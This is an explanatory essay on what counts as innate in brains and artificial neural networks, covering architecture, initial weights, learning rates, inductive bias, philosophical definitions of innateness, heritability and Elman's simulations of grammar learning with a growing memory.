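# What Counts as Innate in a Learning System: Architecture, Initial Weights, Hyperparameters and Content

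## Which parts of a learning system exist before it learns?

A learning system is one whose behavior changes with experience. Brains are learning systems, and so are artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units with adjustable connections between them. A brain already has a particular form before it receives its first sight or sound, as does a network before it processes its first training example. Asking what is innate, or "built in", means asking what that form includes and how much of the system's later knowledge, skill and motivation it determines. Biologists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have long argued over this, often using the same words for different things.

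In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), an essay from a series on AI safety, Steven Byrnes argues that the cortex "learns from scratch" even though evolution gave it a lot of structure. Byrnes means that until the cortex has learned, its outputs are no more useful to the animal than random signals. The innate structure Byrnes describes includes rules for changing connections, rules for turning input into output, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings that can differ from region to region. The wiring plan may be fairly complicated, and Byrnes cites a 2016 study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguished 180 areas in the cortex.

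In adult humans, the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, handles vision, hearing, language, planning and much of the control of movement. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst and hormones. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and has its own sensory and motor circuits.

Experiments are needed to find out whether the newborn cortex is useless. But once we have defined some terms, we can use a network with just two connections to answer the logical question of whether it could be both useless and highly structured.

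### The parts of a learner

A network's architecture specifies its units, which units connect to which, and which connections share a strength. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) compares deep networks to developing brains. It matches architecture to the brain's areas and the pathways between them, and units to neurons or small groups of neurons. The match is loosest for shared strengths. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition, applies one small set of connection strengths at every position in an image. Brain tissue has no obvious way to do this, because each connection between neurons is a separate physical object.

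A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units. Their counterpart in a brain is the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. A network of N units, each connected to every other, has about N² weights and only N other adjustable numbers (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning*).

The initial weights are the connection strengths before learning starts. Engineers usually set them at random. For animals, *developmental BERTology* attributes them largely to the genome, and Zador likewise holds that the genome sets rules for which neurons connect and how strongly. Byrnes differs from other writers on this point, because a cortex that learns from scratch, as he proposes, must start with strengths that are random or no more useful for behavior than random ones.

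The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights. Most artificial networks use backpropagation, which works backward from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Brains must have some rule too, but nobody knows exactly what it is. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews the reasons for doubting that it is backpropagation. One is that backpropagation sends errors back through an exact mirror image of the forward connections, whereas synapses generally carry signals one way.

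A hyperparameter is a setting that controls a learning process but is not learned by it. The usual example is the learning rate, which scales the size of each change to the weights. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, explains that a rate near 1/N averages over roughly the last N experiences. A rate of 0.01 therefore averages over about a hundred, while at a rate close to 1 each new experience nearly erases the old ones. In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that chemicals in the brain control several such settings. Acetylcholine would set the learning rate, serotonin how heavily an animal discounts future rewards, and noradrenaline how readily it tries actions other than the best one it knows. The neurons that release these chemicals sit mostly in the brainstem and reach widely into the cortex, an arrangement that would roughly suit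 a setting applied across the brain.

A training signal is a reward, error or target value that determines how the learner changes. The best-known candidate in the brain is dopamine, because the firing of certain dopamine neurons tracks the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, but this role is disputed. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, trained thirsty mice on a tone followed a second later by sweetened water, recorded dopamine activity as the mice got quicker at collecting the water, and built a network model of the process. The model matched the mice best when a dopamine-like signal set the size of each update, and it ended up performing significantly worse when the same signal carried the error instead. So dopamine may belong under hyperparameters, at least for this kind of learning, or under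 both headings, since the headings describe functions and one chemical can serve more than one.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesize that the brain optimizes a variety of cost functions (measures of how badly it is doing), which differ between regions and change over development. For artificial networks, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, list three components that a designer specifies: objective functions (which produce the training signals), learning rules and architectures. The list leaves out the finished weights because learning produces them.

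That leaves the data, meaning all the input the system learns from. For an animal, this includes signals from its own body as well as from the outside world.

Machine learning and neuroscience use "learning" differently, which can mislead comparisons between networks and animals. Zador points out that in machine learning the word covers any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in a network's parameters. In neuroscience it means a lasting change in behavior caused by the animal's own experience. Evolution fits the machine-learning definition reasonably well but doesn't fit the neuroscientific one. Training a network from random weights therefore corresponds to evolution and learning within a lifetime combined, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". A foal that can walk within hours of birth has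 already been shaped by evolution, so a network with random weights is not its newborn equivalent.

### Inductive bias and prespecified content

Many generalizations usually fit all the examples a learner has seen but make different predictions about the next case, so the data alone can't determine which one the learner chooses. Inductive bias is everything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalization to another. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), used the word "bias" for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same definition, describing inductive bias as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network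 finds.

"Bias" is a neutral term here, and every learner needs some bias. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, infer this from the no-free-lunch theorem, under which any learning algorithm generalizes better on some distributions of data and worse on others. A bias can still be a bad one. At least one of the generalizations that fit the examples so far gets every new case wrong, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* concludes from this that a biased learner can do worse than one that declines to guess.

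Bias can be built into any of the parts described above. Convolution builds it into the architecture. When an image shifts sideways, the network's internal response shifts with it, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to the others. Initial weights can also hold a great deal of bias. Bencomo and colleagues cite a 2020 result by McCoy and colleagues, who used meta-learning (here, training across many tasks to find good initial weights). A network that started from those weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary initial weights needed about 20,000.

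Prespecified content is narrower. It is information about a particular subject that usefully guides behavior before learning. Zador's paper describes how mice react defensively to a looming shape, which may help them avoid birds of prey. It also describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different length and complexity. Pups of one species raised by foster mothers of another still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of a spider that can build a web soon after birth.

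A rough test of what a system has before it learns is to see what it does with no data. The foster-raised deer mouse digs the burrow typical of its species, even though it had no chance to learn from other deer mice. A convolutional network with random weights classifies photographs no better than chance. Its architecture reflects the fact that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image, but it contains no information about cats.

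By the wide definition, prespecified content is a kind of inductive bias, since it is a factor other than the data that affects how the system generalizes. But an inductive bias need not be prespecified content, although people often assume it is. In the comments under Byrnes's essay, one reader offered convolutional networks as evidence against learning from scratch, arguing that engineers invented them because plain networks with random weights were poor at images and needed a built-in bias. Byrnes replied that switching from a plain network to a convolutional one replaces one system that learns from scratch with another. Byrnes is clearly right on the logic, as both networks produce useless output before training. The reader also argued that a real animal may not have time to learn everything without a head start, which is an empirical point that the reply does not refute.

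Some natural cases mix the two. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, has place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Zador notes that a map of space appears when rat pups explore an open environment for the first time, so the tendency to form such maps is innate. But pups are not born with a map of any particular room, and they form a new map whenever they enter a new place. This is a very strong bias, but the content comes from experience. By contrast, monkeys raised without seeing any face prefer faces at first exposure, which looks like innate content, although they must still learn to tell individuals apart.

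### Two weights and one example

Suppose a learner receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, so the correct weights are (1, 1). The learner sees a single training example: the input (1, 0), with target 1. Its learning rule changes each weight by

learning rate × error × that weight's input,

where the error is the target minus the output and the learning rate is 1. This is ordinary gradient descent for a linear learner. Now build the learner in four ways.

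The preset learner starts with weights (1, 1), which give the correct output for every possible input before any training. For the input (1, 0), it outputs 1, so the error is 0 and the weights don't change.

The tied learner has one weight, w, in both positions, so its output is w(x₁ + x₂). With w at 0, it outputs 0 for every input, so its error on the training example is 1. The update to w is the sum of the changes from both positions, 1 × (1 + 0) = 1. The output is now x₁ + x₂, which is correct for every input, including those unlike the training example.

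The untied learner has two separate weights, both starting at 0. The error is again 1. The first weight moves by 1 × 1 = 1 and the second by 1 × 0 = 0, which leaves the weights at (1, 0). The learner now gets its training example right, but it outputs 0 for the input (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1.

The frozen learner differs from the untied one only in that its learning rate on w₂ is 0. After the example, its weights are also (1, 0).

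A second example, the input (0, 1) with target 1, separates the last two.

| Learner | Weights before any data | After (1, 0) with target 1 | After (0, 1) with target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tied | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Untied | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Frozen | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Before training, the tied, untied and frozen learners behave identically, outputting 0 for every input. No test of their behavior at this stage could tell them apart, even though the tied learner needs only one example to get every answer right and the frozen learner never will. More data can even make the frozen learner worse. If it already answers (1, 0) correctly and is then trained on the input (1, 1) with target 2, the whole correction goes to w₁, which rises to 2 and makes the answer for (1, 0) wrong.

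These two learners also illustrate Mitchell's point about generalizations. The training example forces w₁ to be 1 but leaves w₂ open, since x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the example for any value of w₂. The tied learner ends with w₂ = 1 because of its architecture. The untied learner ends with w₂ = 0 only because w₂ started there, so even an initial value of zero acts as an assumption. If w₂ had started at 5, the untied learner would have ended with x₁ + 5x₂, which fits the example equally well.

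The learning rate of 1 is also a built-in choice, and it happens to suit the example. If the tied learner trained repeatedly on only (1, 1) with target 2, its weight would jump from 0 to 4, then to −8, and keep swinging more widely. With a rate of ¼, it would reach the right answer in one step.

*How to Shift Bias*, an article on how learning and evolution interact, distinguishes preferential from exclusive biases. A preferential bias favors some generalizations but can be overturned by enough evidence, while an exclusive bias rules some out altogether. The untied learner's bias toward w₂ = 0 is preferential, as the second example shows. The frozen and tied learners both have exclusive biases, because freezing confines the weights to the line where w₂ is 0 and tying confines them to the line where w₁ equals w₂. Tying helps only because the correct weights lie on its line, and it would fail,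 as freezing does, if the target were x₁ − x₂.

Real systems have all of these ingredients. The meta-learning method that Bencomo and colleagues use finds the initial weights and a separate learning rate for each one. Byrnes's list of innate settings in brains includes learning rates that differ between regions and change with age, as in sensitive periods, the stages of development when an animal learns something most readily. If a rate falls to zero when such a period closes, an untied learner becomes a frozen one, and w₂ keeps the value it had reached.

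The gap between tied and untied weights also grows with the size of the input. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) analyzes a task similar to the two-weight example, but with more positions. Each input has d entries, all 0 except for a single 1 or −1, and the learner must report the sign of that entry. Suppose the learner treats all directions in the input space alike, as a fully connected network does under standard gradient training from suitably random weights. If it has seen fewer than d/2 examples, then at least half the time the next input has its non-zero entry in a position that never came up in training. The training data gives no information about that position, so the learner can only guess and is wrong half of those times, which makes its overall error rate at least 1/4. With a thousand positions, even 499 examples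 would leave the error rate at 1/4 or more. A learner with one weight tied across all thousand positions needs only one example, by the same arithmetic as before.

On another task, where the learner must compare the total squared size of one half of the input with that of the other half, Li and colleagues prove that the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows with the square of d. The number a convolutional network needs does not grow with d. They note that this was hard to prove because a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one. The untied learner can likewise hold the weights (1, 1). The handicap comes from the architecture and training procedure, which together determine which weights are learned when more than one set fits the data.

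When someone calls a piece of knowledge "built in", they may mean that it is present at the start, as in the preset learner, or that the system is bound to learn it from very little data, as in the tied learner. They may also mean that the system cannot learn otherwise, as with the frozen learner, which will ignore x₂ whatever training signal or quantity of data it receives. The line between present and quickly learned is not perfectly sharp. The reader who argued with Byrnes remarked that an innate learning rule could, as its first step, set all the weights to the values appropriate for an adult brain, and it would be pedantic to call the result learned. Outside such extreme cases the distinction holds, and it removes the apparent contradiction about the cortex, since the tied learner starts with no useful knowledge but already has exactly the structure it needs.

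## What have biologists and philosophers meant by "innate"?

Around the time of the Second World War, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the study of animal behavior as a product of evolution. At first they divided behavior sharply into innate and acquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) lists the four marks they used to identify innate behavior: it has a constant form, is typical of the species, develops in animals reared alone, and appears complete in animals that have had no chance to practice it.

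The early ethologists' main tool was the deprivation experiment. For example, they would raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, then see what it sang the following spring. If it sang the normal song, they concluded that the song was innate.

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that this experiment shows only that the bird does not need to hear other birds. The temperature of the egg, the food, or the sounds the bird itself makes might still shape the song. Lehrman also collected studies in which behavior that looked fixed, and that appeared even in isolated animals, turned out to depend on feedback from the environment. Tinbergen largely accepted his criticism, and by 1963 he thought that calling behavior innate was "heuristically harmful".

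In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, Lorenz (1965) kept the distinction but applied it to the source of the information behind a trait. He conceded that every trait needs an environment to develop, but held that two entirely independent processes adapt behavior to the world: the evolution of the species and modification during the individual's life. If a trait fits its environment, he argued, the information behind that fit must have come from somewhere. A woman with calluses on her palms got them from rubbing, so the information about where her skin wears came from her own life. Ostriches are born with calluses at the pressure points on their legs, so Lorenz argued that natural selection must have put the information in their genome. On this account, a trait is innate to the extent that the organism inherited the information behind its fit rather than acquiring it during its life.

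Lehrman replied in 1970 that experiences form a continuum from those that supply information to those that merely support development. Some birds sing their species' song even if they grow up in silence, some need a tutor of their own species, and others need only hear a song, which can be any song. It is hard to say where that last kind of experience falls on the continuum. Mallard ducklings recognize the adult call better if they have heard their own, rather different calls inside the egg, and that experience is just as hard to place.

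The genetic side also has a problem, because not all inherited information is in the genes. The Y chromosome carries information about a mammal's sex in the sense that one predicts the other. But in many reptiles the temperature of the nest predicts sex equally well, and natural selection has shaped the way parents build nests that keep the temperature right. Cofnas (2017), who defends a revised version of Lorenz's view, adds cultural tradition as a further source of inherited information. Lorenz's question still has a clear answer for the ostrich and the callused palm, but not for an inherited disease, which doesn't adapt the animal to anything.

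### Definitions and counterexamples

Taken literally, "innate" means present at birth. That definition includes some learned traits, because babies learn in the womb. For example, a mother's speech before birth influences how her newborn perceives speech sounds. The definition also excludes sexual and parental behavior, which most people would call innate in many animals although it appears only in adulthood.

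Many people would now say that a trait is innate if it is genetically encoded, meaning that the genome contains all the information needed to develop it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that genes code, at most, for the order of amino acids in proteins. Everything further along is an effect of that order, and causing a trait is different from coding for it. Piccinini's *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* gives counterexamples to the looser definition, "caused by genes". The cytoplasm of a fertilized egg is there from the beginning but isn't genetic, and a gene that an engineer inserts during development is genetic but acquired.

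Others treat "innate" as the opposite of "learned". Scars are a counterexample because they are neither learned nor innate. The sex of some turtles is another, since it isn't learned but depends on temperature. Eggs kept above about 30 °C produce females, and cooler eggs produce males. There is also no agreement on what learning is. Some brain structures count as unlearned if learning means testing hypotheses, but as learned if it means any change that sensory activity makes to neural tissue.

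Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, borrowed an idea from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball into another one. A trait in a deep valley is canalized, and for Ariew it is innate to the degree that the same outcome develops across a range of environments. But some outcomes are constant only because the environment is. Practically everyone comes to believe that water is wet, and humans typically pick up the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile* from food and water. Ariew used the bacterium as a counterexample to earlier definitions of this kind and meant his own to exclude such cases. Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, argue that his definition still includes them, because it mentions only insensitivity to the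 environment and not how the insensitivity arises.

A trait can also be insensitive to one environmental influence and sensitive to another. Compared with the songs of song sparrows, the songs of male cowbirds depend much less on other males' songs but more on courtship with females, so which species has the more canalized song depends on which influence a researcher measures.

The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed that a trait is innate if it is psychologically primitive, which means that psychology cannot explain how it was acquired, even if biology can. This rules out learned traits without assuming a particular theory of learning, but it also lets in some traits that clearly aren't innate. If a pill could rearrange the brain's chemistry so that whoever swallowed it knew Latin, psychology could not explain how they acquired that knowledge. A real case is the change of personality that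 can follow damage to the front of the brain. Samuels therefore added that the trait must arise in normal development. Mallon and Weinberg find this addition ad hoc, and they doubt that there is a firm distinction between psychology and neuroscience, which the rest of the definition requires.

Khalidi (2015), in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, defines an innate cognitive capacity as one that can be triggered by an input containing much less information than the capacity itself. Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar has this form: the sentences children hear do not determine which rules are correct, yet children arrive at the right ones. The Latin pill seems to be a problem for this definition too, because a pill contains no Latin sentences, so the Latin it produces would count as innate. Khalidi could reply that a pill able to set millions of synapses correctly would have to contain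 a great deal of information. To settle this, we would need a way to compare the information in an input with the information in a capacity, and Khalidi admits that a numerical measure is hard to find.

By Mallon and Weinberg's own definition, a trait is innate if it develops across the range of normal environments and its immediate cause is a closed process, one that can produce only a few different outcomes as the environment varies. General learning is an open process because it can produce any number of beliefs, so the belief that water is wet is not innate, even if everyone holds it. Eating is also an open process, so the gut bacterium acquired through it is not innate either. The process that builds arms and legs is closed, because a bad enough environment usually prevents a limb from forming rather than causing it to grow somewhere else.

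Northcott and Piccinini offer eye color as a counterexample, since its development has many possible outcomes. The example seems to fail, because the outcomes vary with the genes and not with the environment. A more serious worry is how to decide what counts as one process. If "the process that gave this person the belief that water is wet" counted as a process of its own, it would be closed, and the belief would be innate. Mallon and Weinberg answer that scientists must be able to pick out a process independently of the trait it produces. They grant that if science turns out to have no respectable notion of a real process, the notion of innateness fails too.

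Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, start from whatever lies inside an organism's boundaries when it comes into being, which for a sexually reproducing animal means at conception. All of this is innate. Any later trait is innate to the degree that these intrinsic factors cause it and the environment does not. They measure a cause by the difference it makes. If T(I, E) is the trait that results from intrinsic factors I in environment E, the contribution of the intrinsic factors is

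T(I, E) − T(I*, E),

where I* is some other set of intrinsic factors chosen for comparison. Suppose a man is 2 meters tall. With a friend's intrinsic factors and his own diet he would have been 1.8 meters, and with his own intrinsic factors and less protein he would have been 1.9. His intrinsic factors contributed 0.2 meters and his diet 0.1. These don't add up to 2 meters and need not, because each compares him with a particular alternative. If his friend had the same intrinsic factors for height, the first figure would be zero.

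Whether a trait counts as innate or acquired can depend on which individuals are compared. Ospreys' skill at catching fish can count as either, even though it takes long practice. Suppose that a mutation once made ospreys want to learn the skill. If a bird with the mutation is compared with one that lacks it, by the same lake, the whole difference in skill is intrinsic. If two birds with the mutation are compared, and one was raised without fish, the whole difference is environmental. Northcott and Piccinini accept this result. They hold that a trait is innate or acquired only relative to a contrast, and they deny that being unlearned is essential to being innate.

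### Heritability

Heritability sounds like a measure of innateness, and people often treat it as one. In its broad sense it is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is due to genetic differences:

heritability = variance due to genes ÷ total variance.

Heritability therefore describes differences between individuals and gives no direct information about how any one of them developed. In a population where everyone has two legs except a few people who lost one in accidents, all the variation comes from the accidents. The heritability of having two legs is then zero, although legs are about as innate as anything could be. Conversely, suppose half the ospreys in a flock carry the imagined mutation and all of them live by the same lake. If all the carriers but none of the others learn to fish, the heritability of fishing is 1, even though every bird that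 fishes has learned to.

A highly heritable trait can still be easy to change. If every corn plant in a field gets the same fertilizer, the differences in height may be entirely genetic, yet a better fertilizer might make every plant taller. Likewise, an estimate of the heritability of human values doesn't measure how hard those values are to change.

### Do the properties go together?

Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, collected 26 candidate definitions and found a fault in every one. Some fit no trait at all, such as "genetically determined", since genes never build anything alone. Others fit every trait, such as "genetically influenced", or rest on terms that are themselves in dispute, such as "normal development". After discarding these and a few that had better versions elsewhere on the list, Mameli and Bateson were left with eight properties that they consider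 scientifically useful:

- The trait appears reliably at a particular stage of life.
- Only conditions that are abnormal for the species, given its evolution, can produce an alternative.
- It comes neither from a mechanism that evolved to give different results in different conditions nor from the impact of such abnormal conditions.
- Other adaptive features depend on it.
- An evolved mechanism protects its development from disturbance.
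- An evolved mechanism protects it from change once it has developed.
- It is typical of the species.
- Natural selection spread it by acting on genetic variation.

They then checked nine examples against the list. Grooming in rats has all eight properties and the belief that the Earth is round has none, but the other seven are mixed or uncertain. The human smile appears on schedule at five or six weeks and is typical of the species, but social life and culture then change it a great deal. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that a special diet can prevent, is neither typical of the species nor an adaptation. The belief that water is a liquid is typical of the species and hard to dislodge, but everyone learns it.

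Mameli and Bateson chose these examples to show that a trait can have some of the properties without the others, and they acknowledge that the examples don't show how often this happens. If researchers scored a large sample of traits by how many of the properties each one had, the scores might cluster at the high and low ends, in which case "innate" would refer to something real, if fuzzy, or they might spread out evenly. The answer could also differ between insect behavior and human thought. Nobody had done this count, and Mameli and Bateson suspect that the word "innate" is partly to blame, because it makes the question look settled.

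Mameli and Bateson rejected one definition that comes close to what the previous section called prespecified content. The ethologist Jerry Hogan proposed that a trait is innate if it is "pre-functional", meaning that it is ready to do its job before the animal has tried it out and adjusted it. Mallard ducklings, for example, make the movements that spread oil over their feathers weeks before their glands produce any oil. Mameli and Bateson object that a trait may be ready for one function and not for another, and that earlier experience can help to make it ready, as when the ducklings hear their own calls in the egg. Both objections count against defining "innate" as "pre-functional". They matter much less if we treat pre-functionality as a separate question, since we can still ask whether a system is useful at some task before it has practiced that task.

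Some philosophers and biologists, known as eliminativists, think science should drop the word "innate". Bateson advised in 1991, "Say what you mean (even if it uses a bit more space)". They worry that people use evidence that a trait is innate in one sense as evidence that it is innate in another. Mameli and Bateson accuse evolutionary psychologists of doing this when they argue that selection favored a mental trait because it was useful in the Pleistocene, and that the trait must therefore develop reliably in everyone today. The last step needs its own evidence, because children now grow up in very different surroundings.

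Paul Griffiths doubts that a better definition would help. In his view, the word draws on a folk belief that each species has an inner essence, and scientists return to that belief whatever definition they agree on. To test part of this, Griffiths and colleagues gave people short descriptions of birdsong and asked whether the song was innate. People were more likely to say yes if the song did not depend on what the bird had heard when young and, independently, if all males of the species sang it. Whether the song had a function made little difference. In another study, scientists answered much as other people did.

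Samuels (2016), in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry*, replies that these surveys cover only half of the suspected mistake. They show that people infer that a trait is innate when it is typical of the species. To make the mistake Griffiths describes, people must also infer that an innate trait is something like "unaffected by the environment", which the surveys did not test. Basing a judgment on several separate signs is common in science and harmless in itself.

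Khalidi defends the concept more directly, though only for the study of the mind. He argues that the properties do occur together there, because some cause others. A capacity that needs only a slight trigger does not have to be learned, so it can appear early and will appear in many different environments. He cites an experiment in which chicks raised in circular, rectangular or C-shaped cages were equally able to find their bearings from the geometry of a room. Much of his other evidence, though, is that developmental psychologists infer one property from another. This shows that they expect the properties to occur together, which is the habit the critics complain about.

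Northcott and Piccinini think it doesn't matter whether the properties cluster. They treat "innate" as an umbrella term like "fatal", which covers many mechanisms and depends on circumstances, but which doctors would be foolish to give up. Immunologists speak of innate and acquired immunity without confusing anyone. This defense is fair where the context makes the comparison obvious, but weaker where two fields meet with different ideas of what counts as the organism, the environment and the beginning.

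### Three parts of a network

Networks make a good test of the definitions because engineers know where each part came from. If two definitions give different answers about whether a part is innate, the difference must be due to the definitions. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues drew up their taxonomy of innate constraints with networks in mind, but philosophers wrote these definitions for organisms. To apply them to networks, we treat the training data as the environment and the program that builds the network as the genome.

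The first item is the weight-sharing rule from the tied learner in the previous section, but not the value of the shared weight, which is learned. The second is a set of random initial weights. The third is the weights of a pretrained model. Engineers commonly train a large model on broad data (pretraining) and later train it further on narrower data (fine-tuning), so the model already has its pretrained weights when fine-tuning starts. The table gives two judgments for these weights, one counting from the creation of the network and one from the start of fine-tuning.

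| Is it innate if "innate" means... | Weight sharing | Random initial weights | Pretrained weights, counting from creation | Pretrained weights, counting from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genetically encoded? | Yes | No, unless the program fixes the random seed | No | No |
| not learned? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| canalized (Ariew)? | Yes | No | No | As far as they resist fine-tuning |
| caused by factors intrinsic at the origin (Northcott and Piccinini)? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

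Weight sharing counts as innate under every definition, since the program specifies it and no data can alter it. The random initial weights count as innate under some definitions but not others. They are unlearned and present from the start, but the program usually specifies only the range or distribution they come from, and training can overwrite them, as it did with w₂ in the untied learner.

For the pretrained weights, two of the four verdicts depend on which moment is treated as the starting point. The weights are plainly the result of learning, but at the start of fine-tuning they are as intrinsic to the model as a newborn's brain is to the newborn. How canalized they are depends on the fine-tuning, since a frozen weight keeps its value and one with a high learning rate may soon lose it. Even the unqualified "no" in the second row is open to challenge. If pretraining is partly the counterpart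 of evolution, as Zador's comparison implies, then some of that learning happened before the "individual" existed, and whether the weights count as "not learned" also depends on the starting point.

Northcott and Piccinini suggest that anyone interested in a moment other than the organism's origin can speak of what is innate at time t, meaning intrinsic at t or caused by what was intrinsic then. A newborn's response to speech it heard in the womb is then innate at birth but acquired since conception. Similarly, one engineer can call a model's knowledge of French innate and another can call it learned, and they disagree only if they are talking about the same training run.

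## In what ways can a network be constrained in advance?

*Rethinking Innateness* (Elman, Bates and colleagues, 1996) lists the ways that what a learner can become may be limited, for both brains and artificial networks. It calls an outcome innate if something in the learner significantly constrains it, given the input that the environment normally provides. The constraint can act on representations, architecture or timing, or on several at once.

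A representational constraint fixes the connection strengths that make up a piece of knowledge. An architectural constraint limits the kind of system that does the learning. It can apply to single units, to the circuitry within a region (local architecture), or to the links that connect regions to each other and to the senses and muscles (global architecture). A timing, or chronotopic, constraint affects when developmental events happen. The examples below are selected from Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*.

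| Constraint | Example in a brain | Example in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Particular synapses | Weights set before learning |
| Architectural, unit | Neuron types, firing thresholds, learning rules | How a unit turns input into output, learning rule, learning rate |
| Architectural, local | Number of cell layers, density of cells | Number of layers, feedback connections |
| Architectural, global | Pathways between regions and from the senses | Subnetworks with separate inputs and outputs |
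| Chronotopic | Waves of synapse growth and pruning | Order of the training data, learning rates that change during training |

"Architecture" here covers more than the layout of units and connections. It includes learning rules and learning rates at the unit level, presumably because in a brain they are properties of cells and synapses. But a learning rate that changes during training counts as timing, so hyperparameters fall into two rows. Rewards and other training signals have no row. In a later reply to critics, *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998) mention that the book left out hormones and diffuse neuromodulators to keep things simple. Those neuromodulators include dopamine, so the omission is a large one for anyone interested in motivation.

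The rows are ordered from the most specific and direct constraint to the least. Behavior depends on patterns of brain activity, which depend on synapses, so setting the synapses comes closest to setting the behavior. The number of layers only limits which patterns are possible, and timing works through its effects on other events. Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998), in *Innateness and Emergentism*, justify the same order by how much information the genes would have to supply, which is greatest for representations.

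Training can easily overturn a very specific constraint and be unable to remove a very general one, so this order doesn't rank constraints by how firmly they hold. If the target in the two-weight example changes to x₁ − x₂, ordinary training moves the preset learner to (1, −1), but the tied learner cannot reach those weights.

*Rethinking Innateness* uses "knowledge" only for representations, which it takes to be particular patterns of synapses. Knowledge is then innate only if the genes specify those patterns. The book calls the view that they do representational nativism, and attributes it to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who located the language instinct in the brain's "microcircuitry". It argues that this view is rarely if ever true of the cortex, citing the limited size of the genome and experiments in which transplanted or rewired cortex took on functions suited to its new input.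 Something like it does hold for the worm *C. elegans*, whose 959 body cells are connected almost identically in genetically identical worms, whereas human connections differ even between identical twins.

They point out that every connectionist model has some prior constraints, and they do not conclude that the newborn brain is a blank slate. If preset synapses can't explain why children learn language and mice don't, architecture and timing must explain it. Elman's chapter describes two simulations of the effects of timing.

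### Learning grammar with a growing memory

Elman invented a small language with singular and plural nouns, verbs that agree with them, and relative clauses. A network read one word at a time and had to predict the next. For example, after "the girl who the dogs see", it should predict a singular verb, because the subject is "girl", even though "dogs" is closer.

The network had 26 input units, a main layer of 70 hidden units and 26 output units. Another 70 "context" units held a copy of the hidden units' activity from the previous word, which gave the network a memory. Each word switched on a different input unit, so nothing in the code for "boy" marked it as a noun or linked it to "boys".

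When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on the training sentences. It could make a verb agree with "boys" several words away, but then put "chase" right after "girl". He then tried training in five phases, each with five passes through a set of 10,000 sentences. The first set had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose to 25, 50, 75 and finally 100 percent. This network did well on complex sentences, including ones it had never seen.

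Unlike the network trained on graded sentences, children hear complex sentences from the beginning, but their working memory grows. Elman therefore gave a new network the full language throughout and interfered with its memory instead. At first he reset the context units to random values after every two or three words, then at longer intervals, and eventually he stopped. This network performed as well as the one trained on graded sentences.

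According to Elman, the failed network needed to represent words as nouns or verbs, singular or plural, to keep track of a long sentence, because its memory consisted of its own internal representations. But it could only discover these categories by learning how sentences work. The successful network started with a memory of two or three words, so long sentences were mostly noise to it, but short ones were simple enough to reveal the categories. It could then use those categories on longer sentences as its memory improved. Elman found that the successful network's hidden-unit activity fell into distinct regions for different kinds of word, while the failed network's was poorly organized.

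Elman calls the successful network "innately constrained" to discover the grammar, although its initial weights contained no grammar. The psychologist Elissa Newport had proposed a similar idea about people, called "less is more", in which young children may learn languages better than adults partly because they can take in only small pieces at a time.

The result has not held up well as a general claim. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, used the same network layout and similar grammars, most of which also restricted which nouns could go with which verbs. Some networks trained on a mixture with 75 percent complex sentences from the start, while others began with simpler sets and worked up to it. Across 240 runs, starting with simple sentences never gave the better average result on any of the six grammars, and it was a particular hindrance on the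 one most like Elman's. Rohde and Plaut argue that such networks learn simple regularities first even without simplified input or restricted memory.

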